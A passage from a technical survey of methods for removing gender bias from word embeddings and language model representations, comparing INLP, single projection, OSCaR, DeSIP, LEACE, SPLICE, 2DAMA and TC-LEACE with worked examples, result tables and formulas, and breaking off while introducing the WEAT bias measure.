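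After INLP removed gender information, some first names were no longer closest to other first names. The closest words to *Robert* were originally *Richard*, *William* and *James*, but afterwards the closest was *Pattinson*, the surname of an actor. The neighbours of *Emma* changed from *Emily*, *Lucy* and *Sarah* to *Grint*, *Frain* and *Watson*, and the nearest word to *Sophia* became *Hagia*, as in Hagia Sophia, the building in Istanbul. Without gender, a name's vector mostly reflects the words that tend to appear next to it.

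After INLP, a small neural network, which isn't limited to straight-line boundaries, could still recover the gender of 85% of words. So INLP can remove information people want to keep while leaving enough for a more powerful classifier to infer gender.

#### Whether so many rounds are necessary

Much of the loss of useful information was avoidable. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues replaced INLP's repeated projections with a single one. They averaged the vectors of the male words and of the female words, then removed the direction from one average to the other. This reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male words from female words to 50.6%, which INLP needed 14 rounds to match.

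The single projection changed the rest of the embedding much less than INLP did. For 40 randomly chosen words, it changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours, compared with 43 for INLP. For first names, it changed 24 of 66, compared with 56 for INLP.

INLP improved an embedding's agreement with people's ratings of how similar words are, but most of the improvement came from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender. Ravfogel and colleagues reported that the correlation on one test rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after INLP, and guessed that gender had been distorting the similarities. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by following their single projection with 34 projections along random directions. The correlation rose to 0.478 on average, and 35 random projections alone brought it to 0.447. These results are good evidence that INLP's later rounds mostly removed information other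 than gender.

One well-chosen projection is therefore better than 35 if the goal is to remove gender completely. But it doesn't resolve the conflict between *nurse* and *mother*, because the averages came from the same mixed set of words.

#### The three procedures compared

Dev and colleagues ran all three procedures on the same GloVe embedding. Besides the pairs with gendered words, they used pairs such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The woman bought a bagel", where the correct answer is neutral and any other answer suggests a stereotype.

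| Procedure | Occupation pairs right | Entailments right | Contradictions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 96.7% | 88.8% |
| Linear projection | 39.7% | 86.5% | 71.3% |
| Hard debiasing | 32.7% | 89.1% | 75.2% |
| INLP | 53.9% | 79.3% | 63.4% |

The first column measures how much stereotype each procedure removed, and the other two measure how much factual gender it kept. The more stereotype a procedure removed, the less factual gender it kept on both measures. INLP removed the most stereotype and, even with a list of exempt words, lost the most factual gender. The results may slightly overstate how well hard debiasing and INLP work, because some of the words used to guide them also appeared in the tests.

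The losses nearly disappeared with RoBERTa, a contextual model. It got 98.4% of entailments right before debiasing and between 97.1% and 99.7% afterwards. But Dev and colleagues changed only the first layer, where each token has a fixed vector, and then trained the whole model on the inference task, so the later layers could have restored gender information that the first had lost. A developer who gets finished vectors from a commercial service can change only those vectors, and the embedding model has no later layers to restore what that change removes. The GloVe results may be a better guide for that developer.

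### When gender overlaps with other information

Projection can also remove information that isn't about gender. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) explains why this happens when two attributes are correlated in the training data. Suppose most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women. A classifier trained to predict gender will then use signs of nursing as well as signs of gender, because both help. When INLP removes the directions the classifier used, it also removes some information about occupation. The paper describes an extreme case in which the first projection damages only the non-target information.

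An experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues is consistent with this, although it concerned race. They trained a model to classify tweets as happy or sad and applied INLP to remove information about whether the writer used African American English. They varied how strongly sentiment was correlated with dialect.

| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before INLP | Accuracy after INLP |
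|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% |

Some loss of accuracy is appropriate in the lower rows, because the original model was probably using dialect to predict sentiment. That would explain why its accuracy rose with the imbalance, and a fair model should lose that advantage. But losing it would only bring accuracy back to about 76%, and accuracy fell to 67%, so INLP seems to have removed real information about sentiment as well.

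Gender and occupation overlap in a similar way. When Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from BERT representations of biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. This loss isn't inevitable, since accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1% when they used word counts instead of BERT.

### Removing more components

If removing one gender direction isn't enough, one could remove several. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) tested this in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* on three static embeddings, GloVe, word2vec and FastText. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues, they applied principal component analysis to the differences between paired words such as *he* and *she*. They then removed the first component, the first two and so on, and also removed each component alone.

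The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance in the differences, the first five for nearly 80%, and the first ten for over 93%. Kresin and colleagues measured direct bias as the average size of neutral words' projections onto a gender direction. Direct bias dropped almost to zero once they removed the first component, and removing more components made little difference.

The drop in the direct bias score after projection is less informative than it looks, because the score measures how far words extend along a gender direction and projection sets that distance to zero. If the score uses the first component, the same direction that projection removes, the drop is mathematically guaranteed.

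Scores on the association test WEAT fell more slowly and irregularly, sometimes rising again as more components were removed, and the pattern varied between embeddings. No single component had a strong effect on them. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with INLP, where WEAT scores fell in the first few rounds, rose, and fell sharply again after about 20. Kresin and colleagues conclude that these associations are spread over many directions. The irregularity may also be partly noise, since WEAT uses small sets of words.

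To measure the cost, Kresin and colleagues used two scores. Mean vector displacement is the average distance that words move, where *v* is a word's vector before debiasing and *v′* is its vector afterwards:

$$\text{MVD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|v_i - v_i'\|$$

Neighbour stability is the share of a word's *k* nearest neighbours that are still among its *k* nearest neighbours after debiasing:

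$$\text{NS}(w) = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{before}}(w) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{\text{after}}(w)|}{k}$$

Removing more components steadily increased displacement and, overall, reduced stability. The paper describes this as a trade-off between reducing bias and preserving meaning, with no level of removal that is best for every embedding and measure.

Both scores count any change as damage, including the changes that debiasing is supposed to make. In the earlier example, projection moves *mother* and *father* by 0.6 each and *nurse* by 0.28, for a mean displacement of 0.49. That mean includes the movement of *nurse*, which is the intended correction. Similarly, if *nurse* lost *housewife* as a neighbour and gained *physician*, its stability would fall, although many people would call the change an improvement.

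Removing one component moves a word's vector by the size of its component along that direction. This distance therefore counts as bias when averaged over neutral words and as distortion when averaged over all words. Removing more components can only increase the distance, so it was bound to rise steadily. The decline in neighbour stability is better evidence of harm, but it doesn't show how much of the lost information was worth keeping.

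Kresin and colleagues didn't test factual gender directly, but their variance shares give a rough idea of how much of it is lost. The components come from word pairs that differ in gender by definition. Taken at face value, the paper's formulas imply that removing the first component deletes about 48% of the squared difference between the paired words, and removing the first ten deletes over 93%. Part of that difference comes from things other than gender, such as the extra senses of *man*. Even so, an embedding without the first ten components would have little left to distinguish *he* from *she*.

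### Coordinates and directions in image embeddings

Another approach changes only the coordinates (individual numbers) of an embedding that are most closely related to gender, instead of removing a direction. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an existing method of this kind on CLIP, a model that gives images and texts comparable embeddings. They used photographs of faces labelled by gender, race and age. The method set the 100 coordinates most useful for predicting gender, out of 512, to neutral values.

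A probe, a simple classifier that shows whether embeddings contain a given piece of information, identified gender with 94.66% accuracy before the change and 94.04% after it. Replacing nearly a fifth of the numbers removed almost no information about gender, because the remaining coordinates held much the same information.

Of the 100 coordinates most useful for gender, 37 were also among the 100 most useful for race, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Changing these coordinates therefore risks damaging information about race without removing the information about gender.

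Zhao and colleagues therefore used INLP to find whole directions, removed them, and added back a constant neutral value. They tested how each removal affected all three kinds of information.

| Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Race accuracy | Age accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 5 for gender | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| 10 for gender | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| 5 for race | 94.7% | 27.5% | 59.9% |
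| 10 for race | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| 5 for age | 94.0% | 69.6% | 30.0% |
| 10 for age | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |

Removing five race directions left gender information intact, but removing ten cut the accuracy of predicting gender from 94.7% to 68.3%. Guessing would give 50%. Removing ten age directions lowered it even more than removing ten gender directions did. However, removing gender directions barely affected race or age information. Zhao and colleagues suggest that directions found later are more mixed with other information, and they used five directions in their other experiments.

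The exact numbers don't carry over to words, because the data are images of faces and the probes don't separate factual from stereotypical gender. But the results show that the damage can appear suddenly. Someone who removed five race directions and found no loss of gender information could easily assume that removing ten would be safe too.

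## Removal methods designed to spare chosen information

Plain projection needs only the direction to remove. A method that corrects *nurse* but spares *mother* also needs a specification of what to keep. Researchers have provided this as a list of words, a second direction, a causal diagram, or a label whose relationship with the embedding must not change.

### Four word classes and a trained network

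In *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) train a small neural network on four lists: 223 female words, 223 male words, 1,031 neutral words and 166 professions with a gender stereotype. The network converts any word's vector into a new one, rather than applying a fixed rule to each list, so the method also covers the other 321,000 words in their vocabulary.

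The network is an autoencoder, which has two halves. The encoder *E* turns a word's original vector *w* into a new vector *E(w)*, which is the debiased embedding. The decoder *D* tries to rebuild *w* from *E(w)*. Training adjusts both halves to make a total loss as small as possible:

$$L = \sum_{i \in \{f,\, m,\, g,\, r\}} \lambda_i L_i$$

Each λ is a weight, and each *L* is a penalty for missing one goal:

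- *L_f* is the squared error of a small network that reads the new vectors and should output 1 for female words and 0 for all others. It keeps *mother* recognisably female.
- *L_m* does the same for male words.
- *L_g* is the sum of (*v · E(w)*)² over the neutral and stereotyped words, where *v* is the gender direction. It is zero when all of these words are at right angles to *v*.
- *L_r* is the squared distance between each original vector and the decoder's reconstruction of it, which protects the rest of the word's meaning.

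Two of these goals conflict. *L_g* falls when the encoder discards the stereotype in the embedding of *nurse*, but *L_r* falls when the decoder can rebuild the original embedding, including the stereotype. After tuning, Kaneko and Bollegala gave reconstruction a weight of 1 and each gender loss a weight of 0.0001, so reconstruction probably takes priority in most cases.

Kaneko and Bollegala tested their debiasing method on SemBias, an analogy test that uses an embedding to choose, from four word pairs, the one most like *he* and *she*. With the original GloVe embedding, the choice was a definitional pair such as *waiter* and *waitress* 80.2% of the time and a stereotyped pair 10.9% of the time. Debiasing changed these figures to 84.3% and 8.0%, but an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct the vectors, without gender losses, reached 82.7% and 8.2%. This suggests that nearly all of the drop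 in stereotyped answers came from re-encoding the vectors rather than from the word lists used in the gender losses.

A later comparison by Ding, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference*, supports this. Across the 50,000 most common words, the average size of the gender component was 0.0375 in the original embedding and 0.0366 after Kaneko and Bollegala's method. The method preserves factual gender information mainly because it removes very little gender information of any kind.

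### Turning two directions until they are perpendicular

OSCaR, proposed by Dev and colleagues, rotates an embedding until two directions that should be unrelated, such as gender and occupation, are at right angles. The user chooses the two directions and doesn't need to supply a list of protected words. The gender direction comes from *he* and *she*, and the occupation direction is the first principal component of a list of occupation words.

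The two directions span a plane. OSCaR changes only the two coordinates of each word that lie in this plane and leaves the other 298 alone. Let θ′ be the angle between the gender and occupation directions, so the occupation direction has to turn by θ = 90° − θ′. A word at an angle φ from the gender direction turns by a fraction of that amount:

$$\theta_x = \begin{cases} \theta\,\dfrac{\varphi}{\theta'} & \text{if } \varphi \le \theta' \\[2ex] \theta\,\dfrac{180^\circ - \varphi}{180^\circ - \theta'} & \text{if } \varphi > \theta' \end{cases}$$

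This covers the half of the plane that contains the occupation direction, and a matching pair of formulas covers the other half. Suppose the gender direction points from female to male and the occupation direction is 60° from it, so occupation words lean male.

| Angle before | Rotation | Angle after |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (gender direction, male end) | 0° | 0° |
| 30° | 15° | 45° |
| 60° (occupation direction) | 30° | 90° |
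| 100° | 20° | 120° |
| 180° (female end) | 0° | 180° |

*Mother* and *father* lie close to the ends of the gender direction, so they hardly move. That is how OSCaR spares factual gender without knowing which words have it. (In their experiments, Dev and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the occupation direction stayed still and the gender direction turned.)

The table also shows a weakness of OSCaR, which corrects the lean of occupations as a group but can worsen the lean of an individual occupation. If *engineer* starts at 30°, it moves away from the male end, as it should. But if *nurse* starts at 100°, just on the female side, it moves to 120°, further towards the female end. In Dev and colleagues' tests, OSCaR still reduced stereotyped answers about as well as projection did while keeping more factual gender information.

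OSCaR's rotation also deletes no information. It maps each angle to exactly one new angle, so anyone who knows the two directions can reverse it. This helps retain useful information, but it makes OSCaR unsuitable for hiding gender from someone looking for it.

### Gender differences and causal paths

Ding and colleagues point out that the vectors for pairs such as *bride* and *bridegroom* hold information about weddings as well as gender. A method that removes whatever *nurse* shares with such words will therefore also remove meaning unrelated to gender. Subtracting one vector in a pair from the other cancels most of what they have in common and leaves mostly gender. Ding and colleagues scored how much information about weddings survived debiasing. Their method, DeSIP, scored 7.01, compared with 4.34 for an earlier method that used the gendered words themselves and 11.22 for an ideal result.

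DeSIP uses a causal diagram to specify what information to keep, with arrows showing how gender influences other words. One version identifies proxies, variables that should not carry gender's influence to the word being corrected. The other identifies resolving words, whose link to gender the user accepts, and keeps only the influence that passes through them.

The proxy version has five steps. Here *D* is a set of 11 plain gender differences such as *he* − *she*, *P* is a longer set of proxy differences such as *bride* − *bridegroom*, *Y* is the words to correct and *X* is the remaining words:

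1. Estimate by regression how *X* depends on *D* and *P*.
2. Estimate how *Y* depends on *P* and *X*.
3. Predict *Y* from *X* after subtracting the contribution of *P*.
4. Separately, regress *Y* on *D* and keep the residual, which is the part of *Y* that the gender differences don't explain.
5. Add the prediction from step 3 to the residual from step 4.

The last step restores meaning that the prediction loses. Ding and colleagues admit that this step rests on intuition and needs a more rigorous justification. The prediction and the residual can overlap, so the sum may count some of a word's meaning twice.

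DeSIP changed the embedding far more than Kaneko and Bollegala's method did. The average gender component fell from 0.0375 to 0.0038, and the correlation with people's similarity ratings on one common test rose from 0.620 to 0.686. Ding and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which way words had originally leaned, using 1,000 of the most strongly male- or female-leaning words, and tested it on 4,000 others. It was right 99.8% of the time with the original embedding, 90.7% after hard debiasing and 85.5% after the proxy version of DeSIP, so a great deal of gender information remained.

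The two versions differ greatly in how well they preserve factual gender information. On 40 SemBias questions that used unfamiliar word pairs, the original embedding picked the definitional pair 57.5% of the time, the proxy version 97.5%, and the version with resolving words 50%. The last result may be due to how Ding and colleagues chose the resolving words. They used what they call a heuristic, taking adjectives and nouns that correlated with the gender differences. Stereotypes also correlate with gender, so correlation can't show whether a link is acceptable.

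### Linear guardedness and the smallest edit

None of the methods so far guarantees what it removes. INLP tried to reduce linear classifiers to guessing, a property called linear guardedness, but it worked by trial and error. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, showed that an embedding has this property exactly when the average vector is the same for both genders, a condition that anyone can calculate.

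One half of the proof shows that if both groups have the same average vector, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. A linear classifier gives each text a score that is a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding, so a group's average score equals the score of the group's average vector. The standard losses for training classifiers are convex, so replacing every score in a group with the group's average can't increase the expected loss. When the groups have the same average vector, this replacement gives every text the same score, which is a constant guess.

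Conversely, if the averages differ, a classifier can lower its loss by starting from the best constant guess and adding a small weight along the difference between the averages.

There is an equivalent condition in terms of covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let *X* be the embedding, let *Z* be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let *p* be the share of women. Then

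$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = p(1-p)\,(\mu_{\text{women}} - \mu_{\text{men}})$$

where each μ is a group's average vector. The averages are equal exactly when every number in the embedding has zero covariance with gender.

Even with this property, a nonlinear classifier may still recover gender. If half the women had a value of −1 on some coordinate, the other half had 1 and all the men had 0, both averages would be 0. No linear classifier could beat a constant guess, but a program that checked whether the value was 0 would identify everyone's gender. *MANCE* (2026) therefore follows LEACE with further steps, one of which removes differences in how the two groups' vectors are spread around their averages.

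Suppose we edit the embedding by multiplying every vector by a matrix *P*. The new covariance with gender is *P* times the old one, so the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when *P* turns the old covariance vector into zero. Many matrices do this, including the one that replaces every vector with zeros. LEACE picks the one that changes the embedding least, measured by the average squared distance that vectors move:

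$$P = I - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W$$

*W* whitens the embedding, rescaling it so that it varies equally in all directions. Π projects the whitened embedding onto the direction of its covariance with gender, and *W*⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE subtracts only the resulting component from the embedding.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues' single projection, which removes the direction between the two group averages, also achieves linear guardedness. But it ignores correlations between the embedding's numbers, so it usually moves the vectors further than necessary.

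The guarantee applies only to the data used to fit the edit. On new texts, the averages may differ slightly, and a classifier may do a little better than guessing.

### Keeping the covariance with a chosen label

LEACE makes the smallest edit, but it doesn't distinguish useful information from the rest. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second condition. The user chooses a label *y*, such as a person's profession, and the covariance between the embedding and *y* must stay exactly the same. The method was first called SPLICE and was renamed SPLINCE in the published version.

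The derivation needs only two whitened coordinates. Let the covariance with gender point along (1, 0), and let the covariance with the profession be (*r*, *s*), scaled to length 1 so that *s* = √(1 − *r*²). The number *r* measures how much the two directions overlap, from 0 when they are perpendicular to 1 when they are the same.

Removing gender means that *P* must turn (1, 0) into (0, 0), so the first column of *P* contains only zeros. LEACE then leaves the second coordinate alone:

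$$P_{\text{LEACE}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This changes the profession's covariance from (*r*, *s*) to (0, *s*), so its length falls from 1 to 0.80 when *r* is 0.6 and to 0.44 when *r* is 0.9.

SPLICE also requires *P* to turn (*r*, *s*) into itself. Since the first column is zero, the result is *s* times the second column, so the second column has to be (*r*/*s*, 1):

$$P_{\text{SPLICE}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & r/s \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

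SPLICE replaces the first coordinate with a multiple of the second. At *r* = 0.6, the multiple is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A text at (−1, 2) moves to (0, 2) under LEACE and to (1.5, 2) under SPLICE, and neither result depends on the original −1. SPLICE's new first coordinate has no covariance with gender because it is a multiple of the second coordinate, which had none. In an embedding with more dimensions, SPLICE leaves everything perpendicular to this plane unchanged in the whitened coordinates.

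SPLICE has to change the embeddings more than LEACE does to keep the covariance. In whitened coordinates, the average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 1 + (*r*/*s*)² = 1/*s*² for SPLICE.

| Overlap *r* | Length left by LEACE | Multiple copied by SPLICE | Squared change, LEACE | Squared change, SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.06 | 1 | 5.26 |
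| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.02 | 1 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 0 | none exists | 1 | no solution |

At *r* = 1, *P* would have to turn (1, 0) into (0, 0) and also into (1, 0), which is impossible.

The steep rise before that point is unavoidable for any linear method. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove that a matrix that keeps one direction exactly and deletes another must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. SPLICE's matrix meets this limit exactly in the example, with a factor of 1.25 at *r* = 0.6 and 2.29 at *r* = 0.9. Stretching magnifies noise along with the information, so although a solution exists at *r* = 0.99, it may not be much use in practice.

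Samanta and colleagues also tested a case where clean separation is impossible, using small networks in which two features pointed in exactly opposite directions. Deleting one feature's direction more than doubled the average error on the other, from 0.0203 to 0.0457, and LEACE raised the error almost as much. Retraining only the output for the unwanted feature stopped it from detecting that feature and left the other output unaffected. However, the network still contained the information. When they restored a single number to its value before the retraining, the output's AUC for detecting the feature rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.82.

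### Why retraining the classifier cancels the benefit

Holstege and colleagues prove a theorem that severely limits SPLICE's apparent advantage over LEACE. If two projections remove the same subspace, a linear classifier retrained after either one will make identical predictions, provided it is trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

In the example, the best available score is the same after LEACE and SPLICE. After LEACE, the first coordinate is always zero, so a classifier with weights *a*₁ and *a*₂ and a constant *b* gives a text the score *a*₂*x*₂ + *b*. After SPLICE at *r* = 0.6, the score is (0.75*a*₁ + *a*₂)*x*₂ + *b*. Both scores are a multiple of *x*₂ plus a constant, and the weights can be set to give any multiple.

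More generally, let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be any projections that remove the same subspace. The difference between a vector *x* and *P*₂*x* lies in that subspace, so *P*₁ maps it to zero. Therefore *P*₁*x* = *P*₁*P*₂*x*, and anyone who knows *P*₁ can calculate *P*₁*x* from *P*₂*x*. The same holds in the other direction, so the two embeddings contain the same information.

SPLICE therefore puts the information that LEACE leaves where an existing classifier can use it, without adding any more. This helps in two situations.

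A frozen classifier is one that isn't retrained after the edit. If its weights in the example are (*r*, *s*), the covariance between its score and the profession is *r*² + *s*² = 1 before the edit. LEACE reduces this to *s*², which is 0.64 at *r* = 0.6 and 0.19 at *r* = 0.9, while SPLICE keeps it at 1. Language models are an important case because the later layers usually aren't retrained after an edit to an earlier one. Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on Llama models for this reason.

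Regularisation also makes a difference, because it penalises the large weights needed to amplify a faint signal. After LEACE, the classifier needs the weights (0, 1) to get a score of exactly *x*₂, and their squares add up to 1. After SPLICE at *r* = 0.6, it can get the same score with (0.48, 0.64), whose squares add up to 0.64. At *r* = 0.9 the total is only 0.19. The same score therefore incurs a smaller penalty after SPLICE, so the classifier relies more on *x*₂. Weakening the regularisation would have much the same effect.

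An experiment by Holstege and colleagues fits this account. It uses Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies labelled with each person's gender and one of 28 professions. The researchers removed gender while protecting the embeddings' covariance with profession, and varied how closely gender and profession were associated in the training data. LEACE removes more of that covariance as the association gets stronger, whereas SPLICE keeps all of it by design.

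SPLICE did better with a regularised classifier, but its advantage disappeared as the researchers weakened the penalty. Reducing covariance therefore does not necessarily remove information. In the worked example at *r* = 0.9, LEACE leaves only 19% of the squared covariance, but a classifier that can use large weights can still detect the weak signal that remains.

Someone who publishes an embedding has no reason to prefer SPLICE to LEACE if its users will train their own classifiers with little or no regularisation, but SPLICE could help a great deal if they will use the new vectors in existing software.

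### Separating stereotypes from factual gender

When SPLICE is used to remove gender and keep profession, it protects information about professions but not the gender of *mother*. Protecting that would require removing stereotypical gender while keeping factual gender. These may overlap a lot, since words with either kind of gender lie along the line from *he* to *she*.

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried to separate stereotypes from factual gender in the language models Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024). To find stereotypes, they put 219 professions into sentence openings such as "The salesperson laughed because" and looked at how the model's internal vectors varied with the gender of the next pronoun. To find factual gender, they put 13 word pairs such as *king* and *queen* into the same openings.

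Limisiewicz and colleagues first prove that LEACE can remove the stereotype signal and leave the factual signal intact under two assumptions. The two signals must be independent once the model's vectors are known, and they must covary with those vectors along perpendicular directions. The second assumption corresponds to *r* = 0 in the example above, where the covariance to keep is (0, 1) and removing the first coordinate doesn't change it. They say that real signals are unlikely to be so neatly separated.

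Their practical method, 2DAMA, therefore does not keep the guarantee. It finds the directions that carry gender in each layer and compares how strongly each one covaries with stereotypes and with factual gender. 2DAMA removes a direction unless its covariance with stereotypes, relative to its covariance with factual gender, is below a threshold that the user sets.

In the first edited layer of the larger Llama 2, 2DAMA removed 712 directions and kept 12. Those 12 held about 31% of the covariance with factual gender but only 0.4% of the covariance with stereotypes. Across the edited layers, 2DAMA kept between 31% and 46% of the factual covariance, so it removed more than half. The result is still encouraging because it shows that part of the information about factual gender is in a few directions that contain almost no stereotype.

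To test the effect on the models' output, the researchers subtracted the probability of *she* from the probability of *he* for professions they had held back. They then fitted a line:

$$y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b$$

Here *x_s* and *x_f* are people's ratings of how male or female a word is by stereotype and by definition, respectively, so *a_s* and *a_f* measure how strongly each kind of gender influences the model. A perfect method would bring *a_s* to 0 without changing *a_f*.

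| Model | Treatment | Stereotype, *a_s* | Factual gender, *a_f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.234 | 0.311 |
| | LEACE only | 0.118 | 0.171 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| | LEACE only | 0.098 | 0.159 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| | LEACE only | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 |

In the 13B model, 2DAMA kept 64% of the influence of factual gender, compared with 49% for LEACE alone, but it also kept slightly more stereotype. The trade-off was worse in Llama 3, where the share of factual gender kept rose from 47% to 63% but the share of stereotype kept rose from 32% to 53%. All three models lost over a third of the influence of factual gender with 2DAMA.

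The case for sparing factual gender was stronger in translation, where many languages mark the gender of a profession. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, a translation model based on Llama 2, and measured the gap between its scores for male and female professions. For German, LEACE alone widened the gap from 3.7 to 10.0 points, and 2DAMA brought it down to 3.3. For Czech, LEACE alone widened it from 2.1 to 17.7, and 2DAMA reduced it only to 14.6. A higher threshold, which keeps more directions, cut the Czech gap to 7.2. But it left more of the stereotype in place and produced a gap of 10.1 points in the opposite direction in German, so no single threshold suited both languages.

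### What no method can do

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* puts a ceiling on how much can survive when nobody can recover the concept, even with a nonlinear classifier. The paper (2025) measures information in bits. Let *X* be the original embedding, *A* the concept to erase and *Z* the edited embedding. If *Z* contains no information about *A*, then

$$I(Z; X) \le H(X \mid A)$$

The left side is the information the edited embedding retains about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about the original vector that remains once the concept is known. The proof assumes that there are finitely many vectors, that each belongs to at most one concept group, and that the edit uses only the embedding, not the concept labels.

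Identifying one word among *mother*, *father*, *queen*, *king*, *aunt*, *uncle*, *actress* and *actor* takes 3 bits if all eight are equally common. Once the gender is known, choosing among the remaining four takes 2 bits, so an embedding with no trace of gender can keep at most 2 of the 3 bits. Giving both words in each pair the same vector keeps those 2 bits, so the best possible erasure for these words makes *mother* and *father* identical.

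The one bit lost is all the information about these words' factual gender. A less thorough edit also faces this trade-off. The same paper shows that an embedding that retains *u* bits must reveal at least *u* − *H*(*X* | *A*) bits about the concept, so in this example every bit kept beyond the second is about gender. Keeping *mother* female therefore requires erasing something narrower than gender.

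Another limit applies when the task is associated with a sensitive attribute such as gender. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish global linear guardedness, where the attribute is hidden across the whole population, from guardedness within each task group, such as among nurses and among everyone else. They prove that an embedding can't have both if a linear classifier can still get any signal about the task from the groups' averages.

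Suppose that 60% of the women in a dataset and 20% of the men are nurses, and that a linear score is 1 for every nurse and 0 for everyone else. The score reveals nothing about gender beyond the person's profession. But its average is 0.6 for women and 0.2 for men, and global guardedness requires these averages to be equal. One way to achieve this is to add 0.4 to every man's score:

| | Women | Men |
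|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Others | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The averages now match, but among nurses the score separates men from women perfectly. The edit has also made the task harder by shrinking the gap between a female nurse and a man in another job from 1 to 0.6. When most nurses are women, this is the most common kind of comparison between the genders.

SPLICE is designed to achieve global guardedness while keeping the task signal. He and colleagues show that it must therefore leave gender visible within at least one of the task groups.

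Their alternative, TC-LEACE, drops the global condition. It applies LEACE's mathematics to the differences between men and women within each task group, and keeps the difference that comes from the groups' different make-up. In the example, it would leave the original scores of 1 and 0 unchanged. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier lost under LEACE, and kept the information about the tube within each diagnosis inside a margin that the researchers had set in advance.

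TC-LEACE needs both labels for every item used to fit it, and it protects only against linear classifiers. For gender and occupation, it would also keep the statistical association between them by design, which not everyone wants. Someone could still infer from the edited embedding that a nurse is probably a woman.

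## Measuring the bias that remains

Researchers measure the stereotypes left after debiasing in several ways, which can give very different results for the same embedding. One reason is that some measures repeat a calculation whose result the removal method has already forced to zero.

### Direct bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a score that averages how far neutral words lean along the gender direction *g*:

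$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w, g)|^c$$

Here *N* is the list of words that should be neutral, and the exponent *c* sets how strict the score is. With *c* = 1, the word *nurse* at (−0.28, 0.96) in the earlier example contributes 0.28. With *c* = 0, any word that leans even slightly toward either gender contributes 1, which suits uses where even a slight preference between two candidates is unacceptable.

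For 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, the score with *c* = 1 was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. But randomly oriented vectors in 300 dimensions would score about 0.046, so the measured score was less than twice what chance would produce.

*Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) shows that a bad estimate of *g* can produce a high score for an unbiased word and a low score for a biased one. Suppose two female words are at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their male counterparts are at (1, −2) and (1, 2). The first coordinate separates the genders, but the second varies more, so principal component analysis picks the second as the gender direction. A word at (0, 1) then gets the maximum score of 1 even though it is equally similar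 to both groups, and a word at (1, 0) gets 0 even though it clearly leans male. Something similar happened with BERT, where two unusual word pairs out of 25 largely determined the direction.

Direct bias also leaves out links between two neutral words. In the Google News embedding, *receptionist* is closer to *softball* than to *football*, probably because both *receptionist* and *softball* have female associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias and measure it as the share of two words' similarity that comes from gender:

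$$\beta(w, v) = \frac{w \cdot v - \cos(w_\perp, v_\perp)}{w \cdot v}$$

The vectors *w*⊥ and *v*⊥ are what remains of the two words after projection. The share was 67% for *receptionist* and *softball*, but only 20% for *bookkeeper* and *softball*.

### WEAT

The Word Embedding Association Test doesn't need a gender direction. Caliskan and colleagues modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair up concepts. It starts with the association of a single word *w*, which is its average similarity to one set of words, *A*, minus its average similarity to another, *B*:

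$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w, b)$$

The effect size then compares two groups of target words, *X* and *Y*:

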